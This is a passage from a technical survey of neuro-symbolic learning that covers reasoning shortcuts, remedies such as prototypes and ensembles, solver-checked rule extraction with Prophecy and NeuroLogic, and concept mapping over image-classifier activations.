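Each check took about half a second or less. On the digit tasks, one or two labels were enough to identify the concepts. On BDD-OIA, the algorithm had to fix all 21 outputs, so the rules did not help identify the concepts. This result probably overstates the problem, because Takemura and colleagues derived the constraints for the tasks without digits from only two to eight made-up examples, and a full training set would rule out more mappings.

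The two failures are puzzling. Only the intended mapping is left once the algorithm has fixed every output, so it should finish within 21 rounds, and it was allowed 100. Takemura and colleagues cite the hardness of minimal repair, but that result is about the smallest set of labels, not about whether some set works.

The check examines the constraints, not a trained network, so finding a shortcut does not mean that a network will learn it. Finding no shortcut helps only if training reaches a solution that fits all the labels.

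### Correct sums from misread digits

In MNIST-Half, a network can get every training sum right while misreading some of the digits. It sees only the digits 0 to 4, in four sums: 0 + 0 = 0, 0 + 1 = 1, 2 + 3 = 5 and 2 + 4 = 6. To get these right, it must read 0 and 1 correctly, but two shortcuts remain for the other digits. One reads 2 as 3, 3 as 2 and 4 as 3, and the other reads 2 as 4, 3 as 1 and 4 as 2.

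In *Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems*, Takemura and Inoue (2026) measured how many digits several systems read correctly, then added more sums to the training data. Logic Tensor Networks (LTN) turn rules into fuzzy logic, and NeurASP connects a network to an answer set solver. MatLP is Takemura and Inoue's method.

| System | Four sums | + (0 + 2) | + (0 + 2), (0 + 3) | + (0 + 2), (0 + 4) | + all three |
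|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LTN | 19.1% | 19.1% | 19.1% | 19.1% | 19.1% |
| Semantic loss | 19.1% | 19.1% | 19.4% | 23.2% | 27.1% |
| NeurASP, arithmetic rules | 41.0% | 41.1% | 91.5% | 99.4% | 99.5% |
| NeurASP, digit pairs written out | 41.1% | 97.4% | 91.7% | 99.4% | 99.3% |
| MatLP | 41.1% | 68.3% | 80.1% | 81.8% | 99.5% |

With either shortcut, a network gets every sum right but misreads every 2, 3 and 4. It reads only the zeros and ones correctly, and these make up about 41% of the test images, which explains the 41% in the first column. Since each figure is an average of 10 runs, nearly all the runs must have ended in one of these shortcuts.

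In the second column, the sum 0 + 2 = 2 fixes the 2, which fixes the 3 and the 4, so no shortcut is left. Yet one version of NeurASP stayed at 41.1%, and MatLP reached only 68.3%. These networks had failed to learn the one solution that satisfies every rule. The two versions of NeurASP also show that the same arithmetic can be much easier to learn from when someone writes out the digit pairs.

Takemura and Inoue's results for two other systems, DeepProbLog and DeepStochLog, are hard to interpret. Their table of percentages gives 0.2 for DeepProbLog and between 0.4 and 1.0 for DeepStochLog. These are probably fractions, since random guessing among five digits would score about 20%. If so, DeepStochLog rose from 40% to 100%, which contradicts the paper's conclusion that it stayed stuck in its initial shortcut.

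In another experiment, they removed all the labels for the digit 6 and instead supplied the rule that an image is a 6 if it looks like a 9 when turned upside down. A network can satisfy this rule without learning anything, by never recognising an upside-down image as a 9. A network trained with the semantic loss classified 0% of the upside-down 6s as 9s and recognised 0% of the upright 6s.

### Labels, prototypes and extra tasks

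The most direct remedy is to label concepts in the training images. This can take a lot of work, because a flexible network may fit the labelled combinations of concepts and still get the others wrong. In the worst case, people have to label every combination, and each added yes-or-no concept doubles the number of combinations. Large pretrained models could supply labels with less human work, but Marconato and colleagues warn that these models make mistakes even on basic visual concepts.

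Prototypes need far fewer labels. Andolfi and Giunchiglia (2025), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, use a network that turns each image into a point in an abstract space. The prototype for a concept is the average of the points for its labelled examples. The network classifies a new image by its distance from each prototype, so training has to satisfy the rules and also account for which examples an image resembles. A sum of 10 allows nine pairs of digits, from (1, 9) to (9, 1), as *Soft Symbol Grounding for Prototypical Concepts* (2026) points out, and one labelled image of each digit is enough to identify the correct pair.

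Andolfi and Giunchiglia compared prototypes with other remedies on MNIST-EvenOdd, where the network is trained on only some of the possible digit pairs and their sums. They used the semantic loss, LTN and DeepProbLog, which calculates an answer's probability by adding up the probabilities of all the concept combinations that lead to it. Entropy regularisation rewards the network for using all the digits about equally often. The table gives F1 scores for the digits.

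| Remedy | DeepProbLog | Semantic loss | LTN |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| Reconstruction | 0.07 | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| Entropy regularisation | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.55 |
| Labels for every 4 and 9 | 0.01 | 0.22 | 0.12 |
| Reconstruction, entropy and labels | 0.98 | 0.35 | 0.95 |
| Prototypes, one labelled image per digit | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.95 |

Ten labelled images helped more than labelling every 4 and 9 in the training set. Using the labelled images only to pretrain an ordinary network, with over 150 altered copies added, helped much less. With DeepProbLog, pretraining raised digit accuracy from 8% to 64%, while prototypes raised it to 97%. CCN+, the constraint layer that guarantees valid outputs on ROAD-R, classified 3% of the digits correctly without prototypes and 96% with them.

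Each concept needs its own labelled example, though. On Kand-Logic, a task about the shapes and colours of geometric figures, the F1 score with DeepProbLog fell from 0.94 to 0.65 when one concept had no labelled image, and to 0.42 when two had none.

The method worked much less well on real driving images. Andolfi and Giunchiglia annotated 126 frames from BDD-OIA with 21 yes-or-no concepts each, or 2,646 labels in all. The F1 score for concepts doubled, but only from 0.08 to 0.16, and it varied by about 0.15 between runs. The network also used a wider range of concept combinations instead of collapsing many into a few, which was a clearer gain. The theory behind prototypes assumes that images of the same concept form a separate cluster. This is reasonable for handwritten digits but much less so for a pedestrian who takes up a small part of a street scene.

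Another way to separate concepts is to train on several tasks at once. Marconato and colleagues return to the examples 4 + 5 = 9 and 3 + 2 = 5, and add a second task with the products 20 and 6. The network can still swap 4 with 5, or 3 with 2, because order affects neither a sum nor a product, although they state that only the correct reading satisfies both tasks. A third task, whether the first digit is larger than the second, would rule out both swaps. Extra tasks need their own labels, and this example shows how easy it is to think that a set of tasks is sufficient when it isn't, but a solver can check whether it is.

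### Extra rules and one-to-one grounding

An extra rule can sometimes replace labels. In the driving task, Marconato and colleagues suggest adding "a light cannot be both red and green". If an image shows a pedestrian and a green light, a network that detects the green light but mistakes the pedestrian for a red light breaks this rule. However, a network that uses "pedestrian" for both pedestrians and red lights still passes, because it never detects a red light. In digit addition, no such rule can be added without changing the arithmetic. *Soft Ontology Priors over Latent Concept Posteriors for Weakly Supervised Neuro-Symbolic Learning* (2026) likewise finds that additional knowledge helps only where it resolves an ambiguity that the labels leave open.

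MatLP needs no additional labels or rules. It represents the rules as a matrix in which each network output corresponds to exactly one logical statement. Takemura and Inoue call this one-to-one grounding. They argue that it makes it possible to correct the particular outputs that break a rule, while methods with a looser correspondence can satisfy a rule by making several statements partly true.

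Their results support this only in part. MatLP recognised 92.3% of the missing 6s, but NeurASP, which also has one-to-one grounding, recognised none. DeepStochLog, which lacks it, recognised 97.7%. When 9 was the missing digit, MatLP recognised 65.6% and DeepStochLog 96.2%. Takemura and Inoue accept that one-to-one grounding is not enough by itself. It also cannot supply missing information, as MatLP's 41.1% on the original MNIST-Half shows.

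### Ensembles that reveal ambiguous concepts

If the shortcuts can't be removed, a model can at least be less confident about the concepts they affect. The BEARS method trains several concept networks on the same task and rewards them for predicting different concepts while still giving the right answers. One driving network may take pedestrians for red lights, and another may do the reverse. The networks must all agree on any concept that the task fully determines, so averaging their outputs gives high confidence for those concepts and low confidence for the ambiguous ones.

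A single network of the usual kind can't express this doubt, because it gives each concept a separate probability. In the task with two bits, suppose the image shows 1 and 0, and the network is unsure whether it has swapped them. It should give "1, 0" and "0, 1" a 50% chance each. Separate probabilities of 50% for each bit would instead give all four combinations a 25% chance, including "1, 1" and "0, 0", which lead to the wrong answer.

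BEARS does not correct the wrong concepts. Training an ensemble also takes more computation than training one network, though Marconato and colleagues report that five to 10 networks are enough. BEARS can reduce the amount of labelling needed, since people can label the concepts on which the networks disagree most. Agreement is weaker evidence than disagreement, because all the networks may have learned the same shortcut.

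Marconato and colleagues list four remedies that researchers have tested on the BDD-OIA driving task, including concept labels and prototypes, and none of them removed every shortcut.

### Accurate rules with misleading words

Extracting rules from the swapped driving network would give "stop if there is a pedestrian or a red light, and otherwise go", where "pedestrian" refers to an output that switches on for red lights. The rules are still consistent, cover every input and meet the traffic requirement. They also have perfect fidelity, because the network's action depends on exactly these two concepts.

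A proof does not reveal wrong concepts either. A solver could prove that, for every possible image, the car stops when "pedestrian" is on. It could prove the same thing about the ambulance under the emergency rule, but the ambulance would still drive on when it met a real pedestrian. Marconato and colleagues raise this problem for neuro-symbolic verification, in which engineers state a safety property in terms of concepts and use a trained network to define those concepts.

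The same doubt applies to the names in KBANN's extracted rules and in any rules read out of SATNet. The only way to settle it is to compare the concept with the input, by collecting images with known contents and counting how often "pedestrian" switches on for pedestrians, for red lights and for neither. Concept classifiers trained on hidden layers also need labelled examples of this kind.

If the comparison shows that the network has only swapped two concepts, the translator can exchange their names, and the extracted rules then describe the network correctly. Renaming fails when the network has merged concepts. In the first MNIST-Half shortcut, the network labels both 2 and 4 as "3". The accurate name for that output is "2 or 4", so renaming it can't produce a rule about 2 alone.

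## Prophecy: rules over neuron activations, tested by a solver

A rule can refer to a hidden unit by number, so nobody has to name the unit first. In *Property Inference for Deep Neural Networks* (2019), Gopinath, Converse and colleagues learned such rules from a network's activations and then used a solver to test whether they always hold. In 2025, Gopinath and colleagues published Prophecy, a tool that automates the method.

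### From activations to rules

Prophecy works in six steps:

1. Run the network on a set of inputs and record the activations in one layer, usually near the output. The record can hold exact values or only whether each unit is on (above 0) or off.
2. Label each input by a property of the network's output, such as "the network answers 5" or "the network's answer is correct".
3. Fit a decision tree that predicts these labels from the activations. Each branching point tests one unit.
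4. Follow each path through the tree to its end. If all the inputs that arrive there have the same label, the path is pure, and its tests become the condition of a rule. The number of these inputs is the rule's support.
5. Measure the rule on new data.
6. Ask a solver called Marabou for a counterexample.

Towell and Shavlik limited M-of-N extraction to networks built from rules, but Prophecy accepts networks trained in the ordinary way.

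A small network from the 2019 paper shows how the tree works. Its first hidden layer has the units A = ReLU(x1 − x2) and B = ReLU(x1 + x2). The second layer has the units C = ReLU(0.5A − 0.2B) and D = ReLU(−0.5A + 0.1B). The network chooses class 1 if C is greater than D.

| Input (x1, x2) | A | B | Class 1? |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, −1) | on | off | yes |
| (1, −1) | on | off | yes |
| (1, 0) | on | on | yes |
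| (4, 3) | on | on | no |
| (0, 1) | off | on | no |

When A and B are both on, the network can predict either class, so that path is not pure and gives no rule. The path "A on, B off" is pure, and its rule for class 1 is sound because when B is 0, C is half of A and D is 0, so C is always greater than D.

A shorter rule, "if B is off, the network chooses class 1", fits the five inputs equally well but is false. At (−1, 0), A and B are both off, so C and D are both 0 and C is not greater than D. A solver can distinguish this rule from the sound one by searching for counterexamples beyond the five inputs.

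### Two rules for handwritten digits

Gopinath and colleagues demonstrate the tool on a small convolutional MNIST digit classifier whose last two layers have 32 and 10 units.

| | Rule for digit 2 | Rule for digit 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Layer | 32 units | 10 units |
| Conditions | 15 units on or off | 12 thresholds on values |
| Support in training | 917 images | 4,332 images |
| Precision on test images | 94.66% | 100% |
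| Recall on test images | 18.44% | 78.18% |
| Solver's result | proved against six of nine other digits | proved in 15 seconds |

Among images that meet the condition, precision is the share that the network correctly labels with the digit. Among images that the network correctly labels with the digit, recall is the share that meet the condition. The first rule therefore leaves out more than four-fifths of the 2s that the network recognises, so even a complete proof of the rule would give no assurance about them. The tree can have other paths that lead to "2", but Prophecy selects for proof the rule with the most support, so no other path covers more of the training images.

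The rule for 5 reveals less about the network, although it looks much better. Its layer has ten units, one per digit, so it is almost certainly the output layer, where the highest value decides the answer. The rule requires unit 5 to be above 2,202.6 and the units for every other digit except 9 to be no higher than 1,778.3, so no image that satisfies the rule can be classified as one of those eight digits. Unit 9 can go as high as 2,664, so the solver only has to rule out a 9. The rule nearly restates how the network picks its answer, and it does not describe how the earlier layers recognise a 5. The 2019 paper had already warned that a layer too close to the output can give uninteresting rules.

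The rule for 2 does concern hidden units, and Marabou could not finish the proof. For each of the nine other digits, it searched for an input that meets the condition but gets a higher score for that digit than for 2. It proved that no such input exists for 4 to 9 in the region it searched, but ran out of time on 0, 1 and 3. The process took 20 minutes. The partial result still has some use because it guarantees, for example, that the network will not mistake anything in the region for a 7.

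### What a successful proof covers

Marabou looks for counterexamples among only some of the inputs that meet the rule. Prophecy records the lowest and highest value of every pixel, and of every unit in the chosen layer, across the training images that support the rule, and Marabou searches only within these ranges. A new image can meet the rule but fall outside the ranges because one pixel is brighter than in any supporting image.

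A false rule can therefore pass the solver's check. For example, the rule "if h is above 0, the output is 1" is unsound for the one-unit network, where h = ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1) and the true cut-off is 0.5. Suppose the rule's only supporting inputs are (1, 1) and (0.9, 0.8). Within their ranges, x1 is at least 0.9 and x2 is at least 0.8, so h is at least 0.7 and the output is always 1. The solver would report a proof, but it would hold only within those ranges.

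If the solver finds a counterexample or runs out of time, Prophecy shrinks the region and tries again. The second attempt keeps the pixel ranges but sets every unit in the layer to its value for one supporting image. The third also sets the pixels to those of that image, so the region contains only that image. Its label is already known, so this attempt has to succeed, but it proves only what running the network once would show.

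The second attempt also adds almost nothing, because in a network where each layer feeds only the next, all images that produce the same values at a layer get the same label. A report that a rule is "proved" therefore means little unless it specifies which attempt succeeded.

The 2019 version was less quick to discard a rule after a counterexample. It first added conditions that fixed the on/off status of every unit in the layer that was on for all the supporting inputs or off for all of them. If that failed, it fixed the status of every unit in the layer to match one supporting input, and it discarded the rule only if that failed too. An "on" unit can still take any positive value, so even the narrowest of these rules can cover many inputs.

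A solver also cannot prove that a network's answer is correct, because it is not given the right answers for new inputs. Gopinath and colleagues learned the digit rules from correctly labelled images, but the proofs cover only which label the network gives. The same problem arose with a network that predicts the noise from an aircraft wing section. The rule was meant to identify inputs with an error below 0.192. For the solver, they replaced that condition with a requirement that the prediction stay within 0.192 of the range of outputs seen on the supporting inputs, which a wrong prediction can also meet.

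### Proofs about a collision-avoidance network

The most useful proofs so far concern ACAS Xu, a system that advises drones on how to avoid other aircraft. In 2019, Gopinath and colleagues examined one of its 45 networks, which has six hidden layers of 50 units. The network takes inputs such as the distance, angle and speed of the other aircraft and returns one of five pieces of advice, including "clear of conflict" and "strong left".

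One on/off pattern in the fifth layer covered about 109,000 of the 384,221 recorded inputs, and every input it covered had the advice "clear of conflict". The solver Reluplex proved a version of this rule within five minutes, but only after two rounds of added conditions had made it narrower than the original pattern.

Engineers can use such a pattern as an intermediate step in a larger proof. To show that every input in a region leads to "clear of conflict", they first show that every input in the region produces the pattern, and then that the pattern leads to that advice. Each part of the proof involves only part of the network. Gopinath and colleagues tried this on three requirements.

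| Requirement | Direct proof | Proof using the pattern |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 31 minutes | 7 minutes |
| 2 | none after 12 hours | 1 hour, then up to 2 hours 10 minutes |
| 3 | about 5 hours | 6 minutes, then up to 1 hour 30 minutes |

The first requirement fits the scheme well, although the pattern had to fix 48 of the layer's 50 units. For the other two, the pattern covered only 69% and 58% of the relevant training inputs, and the researchers had to prove the requirement separately for the rest. They ran many searches in parallel, so the table understates the total computation for those two.

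They also split the inputs behind the pattern into smaller regions, each defined exactly by linear inequalities on the inputs. The solver proved the rules for all 3,600 regions, taking about a minute each on average. Inside each region they then fitted a box with a simple range for every input, and did the same for some patterns that the solver could not prove within 12 hours. Experts on the system confirmed that some of the resulting statements were valid and new. The experts also confirmed a finding from a separate experiment on a second-layer rule. At one particular distance and pair of angles, inputs meet that rule whatever the speeds of the two aircraft, so the advice does not depend on speed. The experts could judge such statements because the inputs are named physical quantities, whereas a range for each of 784 pixels would be much harder to assess.

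### Why broad rules are hard to prove

If a rule fixes whether each ReLU unit is on or off, the network reduces to linear arithmetic, and a standard method called linear programming can quickly search for a counterexample. Each unit that the rule leaves free can double the number of cases. The ACAS Xu network has 300 hidden units, so there are up to 2^300 (about 10^90) on-off combinations, although solvers can eliminate most of them without examining each one.

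Adding conditions therefore makes a rule easier to prove, but fewer inputs meet it. In an MNIST network with ten layers of ten units, two rules for the digit 5 fixed all the units in at least the first four layers. One applied to two training images and the other to one. A rule for the same digit that fixed only six units in the last hidden layer had a support of 3,075.

Users who can tolerate some errors can use broader rules. In another experiment, Gopinath and colleagues used rules to stop a larger digit-recognition network early. When an image met a rule at an intermediate layer, the program returned the rule's label and skipped the remaining layers. With rules that were at least 98% accurate on validation images, this cut running time by 22% and lowered accuracy from 99.43% to 99.03%. Using only fully proved rules would lose no accuracy, but the program could stop early on fewer images.

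### Wurm's hardness results

Wurm proves that checking a rule for a ReLU network remains co-NP-complete even if each condition is only a range for a single input. No solver can therefore check every such rule in polynomial time unless P = NP. The proof uses 3SAT, a standard hard problem. A 3SAT formula is a list of clauses, each of which joins three statements or their negations with "or". The task is to decide whether some assignment of true and false to the statements satisfies all the clauses.

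Wurm converts the formula into a network:

1. Each statement becomes an input x between 0 and 1. One unit computes 2x − 1 and another computes 1 − 2x, with negative results replaced by 0. The first stands for "true" and the second for "false", and at most one of them can be above 0.
2. Each clause becomes a unit that adds the values of its three parts and cuts off the total at 1.
3. The output adds up the clause units and subtracts one less than the number of clauses. A negative result again becomes 0.

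The output can reach 1 only if every clause unit is at 1. The rule "if all inputs are between 0 and 1, the output is below 1" therefore holds exactly when no assignment satisfies the formula. For example, if the clauses are "a or b or c" and "not a or not b or c", then setting a = 1, b = 0 and c = 0 puts both clause units at 1, and the output is 2 − 1 = 1. This input satisfies the formula and is a counterexample to the rule. A method that could quickly check rules for every ReLU network could therefore also quickly solve every 3SAT problem.

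As with reasoning shortcuts, a counterexample is at least quick to check once found. Given a list of which units are on and off for it, linear programming can confirm that a counterexample with this pattern exists.

Checking rules against each other is also hard, even without a network. Suppose one rule requires the output to be 0 everywhere, and another requires it to be 1 wherever the inputs are 0s and 1s that satisfy a given formula. The two rules contradict each other exactly when the formula has a solution. Wurm uses a similar construction to show that deciding whether a rule set is exhaustive is hard. Both problems are co-NP-hard for conditions on single inputs, and therefore also for half-spaces, whose boundaries can be slanted. Rules such as "raising this input never lowers the output" are an exception. A constant output obeys all of them, so they are always consistent and never exhaustive.

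These worst-case results rule out a method that is fast on every network, but they do not predict how long a particular check will take. The proof uses networks built to encode logic puzzles. In the MNIST example, Marabou checked one rule in 15 seconds but timed out on another for the same network, and a timeout is not evidence that a rule is false.

The 2019 work on ACAS Xu had already verified extracted rules when Wurm wrote that, to the author's knowledge, nobody had attempted it. The 3,600 rules proved in 2019 have exactly the form that Wurm studies, with linear inequalities on the inputs as conditions and a statement about the output as the conclusion.

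### Rules as alarms, without proofs

Prophecy can also learn rules that predict when a network is wrong. In the MNIST example, one such rule flagged 30% of the misclassified test images (its recall), and 80% of the images it flagged were misclassified (its precision).

*Evaluating Deep Neural Networks in Deployment* (Pinconschi, Abreu and colleagues, 2024) was the first study to use Prophecy to monitor whether the answers of a network in operation are correct. The researchers fitted a tree to each of several layers to separate correct answers from incorrect ones. For a new input, each tree classifies the network's answer as correct or incorrect, the majority decides, and a tie counts as "uncertain". They compared this with two other monitors on 29 networks for tables of data, such as bank records, and one for images. DeepInfer, one of the other monitors, generally gave the best results but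 had to be modified to handle images. Only Prophecy worked on both kinds of data without changes. Two of the four researchers also developed Prophecy, so the ranking is unlikely to be biased against it.

A monitor has to be fast, but searching a long list of rules is slow. The 2025 version uses the decision tree directly, which cut the time per check by about 70% on average. The predictions are still statistical, and no solver has confirmed them.

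Gopinath and colleagues also tried Prophecy on CLIP, a much larger model that matches images with captions. CLIP labelled 98.12% of 5,173 pictures of cars and trucks correctly. They recorded 263,168 activations from one layer for each of 400 correctly labelled pictures and all 97 mislabelled ones, and Prophecy found rules in 81 seconds.

| Rule for | Precision in training | Precision on test images | Recall on test images |
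|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 100% | 66.99% | 69.00% |
| Wrong answers | 100% | 36.36% | 8.16% |

The test figures do not support Gopinath and colleagues' view that the rules are promising. The percentages imply a test set of 100 correct cases and 49 errors. The first rule matched 103 of these images, of which 69 (67%) were correct cases. The share of correct cases in the whole test set is also 67%, so the rule did no better than picking images at random. The second rule matched four of the 49 errors. With so many activations and only about 350 training images, a tree can easily end up with thresholds that fit by accident.

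The second attempt used separate rules for cars and trucks. The rule learned for correctly labelled cars had a precision of 59%, which is better than chance, since such cars made up about 34% of the test set. But the rule may only distinguish cars from trucks. The experiment shows that Prophecy can process a model of this size, and it did not include a solver check.

### NeuroLogic: covering whole classes

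Prophecy keeps the pure paths and ignores inputs those paths don't cover. NeuroLogic, the method in *Decoding Interpretable Logic Rules from Neural Networks* (Geng, Xu and colleagues, 2025), also turns activations into rules, but it is meant to describe every class as a whole.

For each class, NeuroLogic first finds units that are on for nearly all of the class's inputs and are specific to that class. It then finds the units one layer back that contribute most to them, and gives each of these the threshold with the highest purity. Purity is the share of the class's inputs for which the unit's activation reaches the threshold, plus the share of other inputs for which it doesn't. If the activation reaches the threshold for 90% of the class's inputs and stays below it for 80% of the others, the purity is 1.7 out of a possible 2.

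Each thresholded unit is now a statement that is true or false for a given input. NeuroLogic records every combination of these values that occurs in the class's training data and joins the combinations with "or". If four units showed the combinations 1111, 1110 and 1101, the rule would accept only those three.

On a data set of 150 iris flowers, a few merged rules reproduced the network's results exactly. Larger networks needed many more combinations and lost some accuracy.

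| Network | Its accuracy | Accuracy of the rules | Combinations per class |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 256 units per layer (test images) | 97.64% | 89.38% | about 1,637 |
| ResNet-50 on ImageNet photographs | 76.13% | 71.27% | 236 |

The MNIST rules cover far more than Prophecy's single rule for the digit 2, but they contain about one combination for every four training images, which is too many for anyone to read. The rules give no answer when an image matches no class or more than one, which is safer than guessing. When Geng and colleagues then described each unit's condition by the pixels it responds to instead of its activation, accuracy fell to 83.44%.

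The rules were tested only on data, without a solver. The ResNet rules probably could not be proved for all possible activations. Each combination sets conditions on only 15 units in the layer, so the rule doesn't prevent the other units from giving another class a higher score.

For ResNet, Geng and colleagues also inspected the image regions that activate each unit and named some units. This produced the rule that an image with a nose, ears and legs shows an English springer, a breed of dog. All 892 springer images they counted satisfy the rule. This result measures recall and doesn't show how many photographs of other dogs also satisfy the rule.

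## Image classifiers: naming internal states and reasoning over the names

Prophecy's rules refer to units by number, and Geng and colleagues had to look at pictures to name even a few of ResNet's units. Other researchers start with named concepts that people already use, train a small classifier to recognise each concept in the network's internal state, and apply ordinary logic to the results.

### From activations to an ontology

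*Aligning Artificial Neural Networks and Ontologies towards Explainable AI* (de Sousa Ribeiro and Leite, 2021) names the internal states of image classifiers and reasons over those names, using simple drawings of trains. Three convolutional networks were trained on 25,000 images each, and each learned to recognise one type of train (A, B or C) with about 99% accuracy. The training labels gave only the type, so each network had to learn that wagons or their contents mattered without labels for those features.

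They also wrote an ontology, which is a set of concepts with logical relations between them. The part about type B includes these statements:

- A type B train is a passenger train or a long freight train.
- A long freight train is a train that is both long and a freight train.
- A train with at least two long wagons, or at least three wagons of any kind, is long.
- A train with at least two freight wagons is a freight train.

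A "mapping network" takes about 10,500 activations from the later layers of the main network and predicts whether one of these concepts applies, such as whether the train is long. It has either one unit or 16. Training it does not change the main network. De Sousa Ribeiro and Leite used 800 labelled images to train each mapping network and another 200 to choose the better version.

In one example, the main network correctly classifies a train as type B. Based on the ontology alone, the reason could be that it is a passenger train or that it is a long freight train. The mapping networks classify it as long, as a freight train and as not a passenger train. A reasoning program then searches for a justification, which is a set of statements that implies the output but no longer does so if any statement is removed. It returns "this train is long", "this train is a freight train" and the first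 two statements in the list above.

The same method can expose a contradiction. Suppose the main network had classified the image as "not type B" while the mapping networks gave the same three outputs. The ontology would imply type B, so the main network, a mapping network or the ontology must be wrong. The mapping networks for "long", "freight" and "passenger" are 97.0%, 94.9% and 94.3% accurate. If their errors are independent, at least one of them is wrong on about 13% of images, while the main network is wrong on about 1%, so most contradictions would probably come from the mapping networks. De Sousa Ribeiro and Leite mention the risk of contradictory results and suggest removing as few observations as possible to make the rest consistent, but they did not test this.

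### How well the mapping works

De Sousa Ribeiro and Leite also searched for the activations that each mapping network needs. The search moves back from the output layer and repeatedly discards the 20% of activations that contribute least. On average, 5% of the activations were enough.

| Concept | Main network | Accuracy with all activations | Accuracy with selected activations | Activations selected |
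|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty train | A | 99.4% | 99.4% | 2 |
| War train | A | 97.2% | 99.3% | 4 |
| Long train | B | 96.7% | 97.0% | 534 |
| Freight train | B | 95.2% | 94.9% | 1,247 |
| Mixed train | C | 94.8% | 97.5% | 14 |

These concepts are among the four easiest to extract from each network. With few labelled images, a mapping network was usually more accurate than a new convolutional network trained on the images, so the main network had already computed part of what is needed to identify the concepts.

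A mapping network might still pick up meaningless correlations among thousands of activations. To check for this, one test compared how well mapping networks recognised relevant and irrelevant concepts. A concept is relevant to type B if learning that it applies can settle whether a train is type B when the other known facts do not. Mapping networks generally recognised relevant concepts best, and none could recognise open-roofed wagons, which are irrelevant to all three types. This suggests that they depended on information the main networks had kept, rather than simply learning to recognise objects from scratch.

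The researchers also moved a grey square across each image and watched how the mapping network's scores changed. When the square covered the only passenger wagon, the score for "has a passenger wagon" dropped. In an image with two long wagons, the score for "has a long wagon" dropped only when the square partly covered both. The researchers could make sense of the response in 94% of 1,200 such tests.

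They then generated justifications for 1,000 images of each type, counting a justification as correct if its concepts were true of the drawing. Every justification was correct for 85.5% of the type A images, 94.2% of type B and 90.6% of type C. De Sousa Ribeiro and Leite accept that the network may have reached its answer in some other way.

The method also needs someone to write the ontology. In a follow-up paper, *Looking Inside the Black-Box* (2022), Ferreira, de Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues instead learned a logical theory from the concepts that the mapping networks output.

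### Information that the network does not use

The main objection to this approach is that a classifier can read a concept from a hidden state even if the network never uses that concept. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (Sawant and Krejčí, 2026) raises this problem for linear probes, the simplest mapping networks, which have a single unit.

Suppose a network has two hidden units, one that measures the train's length and one that counts circles. The output unit gives the first a weight of 1 and the second a weight of 0. A probe can read the number of circles perfectly, but changing that number cannot affect the output. A justification that mentioned circles would therefore describe the image correctly but misstate how the network reached its output.

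In a milder case from the train experiments, a mapping network could recognise long trains from network C's internal states, although length is irrelevant to the definition of type C. Most type C trains in the images were long. Network C may have used length as a clue or kept the information without using it, and the accuracy of the mapping does not show which.

Researchers can test whether a justification reflects how the main network works by intervening on its hidden state. They change the activations so that the mapping network detects a different concept, then run the remaining layers and observe the output. For the long freight train, they would alter the activations until the mapping network no longer detected "freight train" but its other outputs stayed the same. According to the ontology, the train would no longer be type B. If the main network still classified it as type B, the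 justification would probably be wrong about how the network works. *On Modifying a Neural Network's Perception* (de Sousa Ribeiro and Leite, 2023) presents a method for making such changes and tests it on artificial images and on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs.

*Semantics for Global and Local Interpretation of Deep Neural Networks* (2019) reports an experiment that changed a network's internal units as it classified 50,000 ImageNet photographs. Changing many units together, along a direction associated with a concept, raised the score for the correct class by about 20%, while changing a single unit associated with the concept hardly affected it. A comparison change, meant to rule out the size of the change as the cause, had almost no effect.

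Interventions can mislead too. If no real image produces the altered state, the network's response is weak evidence of how it normally behaves. The network may also store the same information in two places, so that changing one copy has no effect even though the network normally uses both. A clear effect in the predicted direction is therefore better evidence than no effect.

### Questioning a network and correcting it

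Mapping networks only describe a network. Wagner and d'Avila Garcez (2024), in *A Neurosymbolic Approach to AI Alignment*, also let a person reject what the description shows and train the network to behave differently. They use Logic Tensor Networks, which score formulas with fuzzy logic:

1. The user collects images that show a concept and images that don't, and trains a linear probe to separate them by their hidden activations.
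2. The user writes a formula that combines the concepts with the network's outputs, and the program calculates its truth value for one image or a whole set.
3. If the user dislikes the result, the user adds a different formula, and further training adjusts the network to make that formula truer.

Wagner and d'Avila Garcez tried this on GoogLeNet, an image classifier trained on ImageNet. They trained probes for stripes, dots, zigzags and members of the horse family, using 150 images with each concept and 150 without it. The formula "if something belongs to the horse family and has stripes, it is a zebra" had a truth value of 0.98 over 3,000 images. That figure means little unless many of the images show striped members of the horse family, because the formula is trivially true for all the others.

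Wagner and d'Avila Garcez then showed the network a quagga, an extinct animal with brown stripes. The probes detected a striped member of the horse family, and the network called it a zebra. They supposed that a user objected, and added a probe for black-and-white objects along with the rule "a striped member of the horse family that is not black and white is not a zebra".

| | Before retraining | After five rounds |
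|---|---|---|
| Truth of the new rule | 0.09 | 0.94 |
| Network's score for "zebra" on the quagga | classified as a zebra | 0.08 |

Training could have satisfied the rule trivially by making the network stop detecting stripes or horses. That did not happen with the quagga, for which "striped and in the horse family" still had a truth value of 0.97. But the demonstration covers one animal, and these figures don't show whether the network still classified everything else as well as before. The method also enforces whatever the user believes. Biologists regard the quagga as a subspecies of the plains zebra, so the network's original answer was defensible.

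Wagner and d'Avila Garcez also summarise earlier experiments on predicting income, credit risk and repeat offending. SHAP, a tool that estimates how much each input contributes to a prediction, helped reveal that the networks treated men and women unequally. The researchers then added a constraint to the training, which for credit required men and women in matching risk classes to have the same predicted rate of default on average. Fairness measures improved, and the networks remained about as accurate as those trained with existing fairness methods. This constraint was easier to ground than the one about zebras because gender is recorded in the data, so nobody has to read it from hidden units.

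A model can also take over the user's role in the loop. In *Think-Verify-Revise* (Afshari, Basci and colleagues, 2026), a model that handles both images and text proposes rules from three examples, and a Logic Tensor Network tests them and returns the results for revision. The system found valid Sudoku constraints for boards made from four kinds of images. Sudoku is a favourable case because its rules very probably appear in the large amounts of text used to train such a model.

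### Rules that replace the final layers

Each filter in a convolutional network detects one pattern and maps where it occurs in the image. *NeSyFOLD* (Padalkar, Wang and Gupta, 2024) turns the filters in the last convolutional layer into conditions of rules.

The method first reduces each filter's map to one number that measures its overall strength. A filter counts as "on" if this number exceeds 0.6 times its average over the training images plus 0.7 times its standard deviation. If the average is 10 and the standard deviation is 4, the threshold is 8.8. A learning program called FOLD-SE-M then finds rules such as "the image shows a bathroom if filter 54 is on and filter 3 is off, unless an exception applies". To classify an image, the method tries the rules in order and uses the first that fits.

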